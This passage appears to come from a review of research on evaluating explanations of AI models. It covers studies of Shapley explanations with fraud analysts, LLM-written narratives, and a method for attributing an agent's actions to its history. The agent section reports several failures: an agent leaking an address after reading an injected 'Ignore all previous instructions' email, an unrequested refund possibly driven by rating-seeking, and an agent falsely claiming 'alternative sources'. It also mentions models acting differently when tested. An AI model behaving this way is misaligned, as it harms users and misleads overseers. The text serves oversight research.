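In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. Reviewers saw the details of a case and a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley shares and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

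The study compared eight kinds of Shapley value, which differed only in where the values for absent features came from. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with having no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
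| The average of each feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values spread evenly over the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real reference cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that go with the present features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases that get a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
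| Cases with model scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but reviewers were clearly more confident with three of the variants: the averages, the conditional values and the altered cases. If they would otherwise have rated their confidence as strong half the time, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%.

The study can't rule out modest effects on accuracy. For the variant that uses zeros, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval would put their accuracy with one between about 74% and 86%.

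The clarity ratings suggest that a good technical score does not reliably predict what people find useful. The variant that uses zeros did best in a deletion test, but reviewers found it the most confusing. They found the explanations clearest when the method drew each absent feature separately. Doing so ignores all correlations and readily produces impossible cases, so a clear explanation is no sign that the method tested the model on realistic inputs.

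Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Higher confidence is only indirect evidence of this, because people can feel surer without deciding differently. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues measured reliance directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about strangers' incomes or students' grades, some with a written explanation. With explanations, people followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but they were no more accurate than with predictions alone. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, so this doesn't show that Shapley charts have the same effect.

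### Earlier experiments with fraud analysts

Two earlier experiments used the same three professional analysts, who reviewed payments to an online retailer that the retailer's model was unsure about. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first, and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the second. "Revenue lost" is the cost of wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

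| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and model score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
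| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In a 2021 experiment, analysts were less accurate when they saw the model's score. Adding SHAP seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but the difference between the score alone and the score with SHAP wasn't statistically significant. Half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. Analysts also had to approve or decline every payment, although they could normally pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague.

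Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the option to escalate and the real fraud rate of about 15%. At that rate, someone who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, so they judged the analysts mainly by revenue and speed. SHAP didn't significantly change the revenue lost, but it added 16 seconds to the average review. About 6 of those seconds come from a slightly higher escalation rate, because the researchers added 600 seconds for each escalated case.

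The analysts made decisions about as well with random or irrelevant features as with SHAP, although they rated the quality of their information much lower when they saw those features. They were sure of 27% of their decisions with SHAP and 24% with the score alone, which is not a significant difference. Another explanation method, LIME, raised the figure to 36% without improving decisions.

Three analysts is a very small sample, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. They saw SHAP explanations first and the random and irrelevant features last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. The order could explain why SHAP slowed them down more, but not why it failed to help.

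These experiments all measured whether people judged the cases better, not whether they found out why the model gave its scores. A loan officer could learn from an attribution that the model penalises a neighbourhood without getting any better at predicting who will repay. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using Shapley explanations for routine decisions than against using them for audits. A fairer test for auditors would use several models, only some of which penalise the neighbourhood, and check whether people identify the penalising models more often with attributions than without.

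### Retelling the numbers in prose

Shapley charts are hard for non-specialists to read, so some researchers use language models to turn them into text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts, two of them based on SHAP, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's self-rated understanding of the model by 0.35 points and their trust in its prediction by 0.26 points.

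Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people really understood more. Some of the text could also have raised trust for reasons unrelated to the chart. For example, the text beside a picture of a faulty circuit board mentioned that such pictures had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

There is some evidence that prose can improve understanding. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which people who read stories based on SHAP values understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the values themselves. The stories didn't change how often people agreed with the model.

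Text that explains SHAP values also has to report them correctly. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) examined 100 texts, each about the four features with the largest SHAP values. About 30 got a feature's rank, direction or value wrong. One text said weekend drinking improved a student's chances of passing, although the SHAP value for drinking was negative. The researchers took these texts from the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the texts against the SHAP table and rewrote them, the number with errors fell to three. But in versions of the system that also asked for smoother prose, the ranking of features became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

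Such a check finds only differences between the text and the table. In the loan example, "your neighbourhood added 0.133 to your score" would pass the check, although the applicant's score would fall by more than 0.133 at another address.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good prose leads to better judgments, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity consumption. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers. They always had the SHAP values, so the comparison isolates what the prose adds.

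| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how a forecast would change if its main inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. To make forecasts unreliable, the researchers had falsified the record of past consumption, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm one. The text described the resulting attributions as if they made sense. Readers accepted 85% of the bad forecasts with the text, compared with 70% without it. This is the most worrying result for oversight, because a fluent account of the model's reasons made it harder for readers to notice that the model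 had gone wrong.

In another test, the readers got a text about the wrong week. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one, and the difference between the two texts wasn't significant. Much of the small rise seems to have come from having any explanation at all. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would sway people even more. But people may also have more to gain from prose, because a language model can read a table of numbers without help.

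### Tracing an agent's action through its history

Many language models now work as agents, taking a series of steps and using tools such as search engines or email. To explain one action, an overseer may have to search a long history of messages, tool results, stored memories and the agent's own notes. The overseer can start with the agent's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Models also leave influences out of their explanations, as GPT-3.5 did when it chose between two nurses. Overseers therefore have a greater need for accounts that don't depend on what the model says about itself.

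*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attribution method and illustrates it with a customer service agent. A customer asks about a delayed parcel, and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The agent's history includes a memory that past refunds earned high ratings.

The method splits the history into components, such as the customer's message, a tool result or a retrieved memory. It then reveals them to the model one at a time, in their original order, and measures how likely the model is to take the action after each one. The score of component i is

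$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

where a is the action and C₁ to C_i are the components revealed so far. A large positive score means that the action became much more likely once the model had read that component.

Suppose the probability of a refund is 1% after the customer's message, 2% after a tool result that confirms the delay, and 40% after the memory. In natural logarithms, the tool result scores 0.69 because it doubles the probability, and the memory scores 3.00 because it multiplies the probability by 20. The scores add up to the whole change in log probability, 3.69, as efficiency would require.

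This isn't a Shapley method, because it uses only one order of arrival. Suppose that the memory without the tool result would also have raised the probability only to 2%. The two components would then play identical roles, and neither would have much effect without the other. If the agent had retrieved the memory first, the memory would have scored 0.69 and the tool result 3.00. A Shapley method would average over both orders and give each component 1.84.

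The choice of order also matters when two components are redundant. If either of two memories in the history would have been enough to produce the refund, the method would give nearly all the credit to the first. An overseer might then delete that memory and find that the agent still issues refunds. Averaging over orders would give the two memories equal credit.

For a history with ten components, following the original order takes ten measurements, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values. It also avoids histories that could never occur, such as one with a tool result but no request to the tool, which averaging over all orders would require. Using one order is the extreme case of asymmetric Shapley values, which allow only orders that put causes before effects.

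The component with the highest score may not be where the action originated. In one case Qian and colleagues tested, a user reported a rainstorm, and the agent recorded the high risk in its memory, then moved a delivery from the front door to the garage. The agent's record got the highest score, not the user's report. To find where the decision started, an overseer would have to trace the record back to the user's message.

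### From components to sentences

The second stage looks for the decisive sentences within high-scoring components. For each sentence s, the method measures how far the log-probability of the action falls when it removes s from the history H. It also compares the log-probability given s alone with that given the full history. It then adds the two results:

$$\bigl[\log p(a\mid H)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s)\bigr]+\bigl[\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H)\bigr]=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s)$$

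The log-probability given the full history cancels out. What remains compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

This score is more closely related to Shapley values than the first stage is. It ranks sentences in the same order as the average of what each adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last. In the loan example, that average would be 0.45 for debt, 0.25 for late payments and 0.15 for the neighbourhood, close to the Shapley shares of 0.433, 0.233 and 0.133. But the scores themselves would be 0.10, −0.30 and −0.50, even though none of the three facts ever lowers the applicant's score. An overseer should therefore use only the ranking.

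Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight histories produced by agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. They designed seven of these themselves and took the eighth from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The refund case isn't one of the eight. Five people marked the sentences in each history that they thought had most likely contributed to the action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it.

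| Method for ranking sentences | Top sentence correct | At least one of top three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Removal plus sentence alone | 93.8% | 100% |
| Removal only | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| ContextCite, which fits a linear model to many removals | 81.3% | 93.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 16 components. If so, the lead in the first column comes from just two of them. The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because the annotators judged what seemed likely to have influenced the model. In several cases the answer was fairly obvious. For example, one agent leaked a user's address after reading an email that told it to "Ignore all previous instructions", and the method picked out that sentence.

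A more convincing test would remove the top component, run the agent again many times, and count how often it still takes the action. In the refund case, if the agent took the action in 40% of runs with the memory and 2% without it, that would be strong evidence that the memory mattered, whether or not people found the memory a natural explanation.

The method can still help an overseer check what an agent says it did. One agent failed to find a report that it was supposed to turn into a training manual. It wrote the manual anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The highest attribution score went to the user's request, which had described the report's main findings, rather than to anything the agent had found. This gave an overseer good reason to doubt the claim without asking the agent.

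### What triggered the action and what it was for

Qian and colleagues call what they find the "internal drivers" of an action, but their method scores only text in the agent's history. In the refund case, it identifies the memory as the trigger. An overseer would probably also want to know what the agent meant the refund to achieve. The agent may have wanted a high rating, or it may have wanted to satisfy the customer and taken the ratings as evidence of what customers like. It may also have had no such aim and just repeated what the memory recorded. The memory makes a refund more likely in all three cases, so the scores could be identical.

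Even a large Shapley value for a concept such as "ratings" would likewise show only that the agent responds to ratings, not that it seeks them.

To learn about aims, an overseer has to create situations in which different aims lead to different actions. Two changes to the refund case would separate the three possibilities:

| Change to the case | Agent seeks high ratings | Agent seeks to satisfy the customer | Agent repeats past actions |
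|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that nobody will rate this conversation | fewer refunds | about as many | about as many |
| The customer needs the parcel, not the money, but the rating software favours refunds | about as many | fewer refunds | about as many |

The overseer would run each version many times and compare how often the agent issues a refund. With 100 runs of each, chance alone would rarely produce a fall from 40% to 20%. If neither change affected the refund rate, the third explanation would become more likely, although the agent might also have failed to understand the new information.

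One pair of changes wouldn't establish an aim. An agent that seeks high ratings should also pursue them in other ways, such as flattering customers or asking only satisfied ones for a review, even when no memory mentions refunds. If it did so across many unrelated tasks, that would be much stronger evidence of the aim than any analysis of a single refund. The agent might behave differently if it knew it was being tested, so the tests should resemble its ordinary work.

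Researchers could also look for evidence inside the model. If they found a feature that seemed to represent ratings, they could suppress it and see whether refunds became rarer only in conversations that someone would rate. If refunds fell in all conversations, the result would be less informative, because suppressing the feature might have prevented the agent from understanding the memory.
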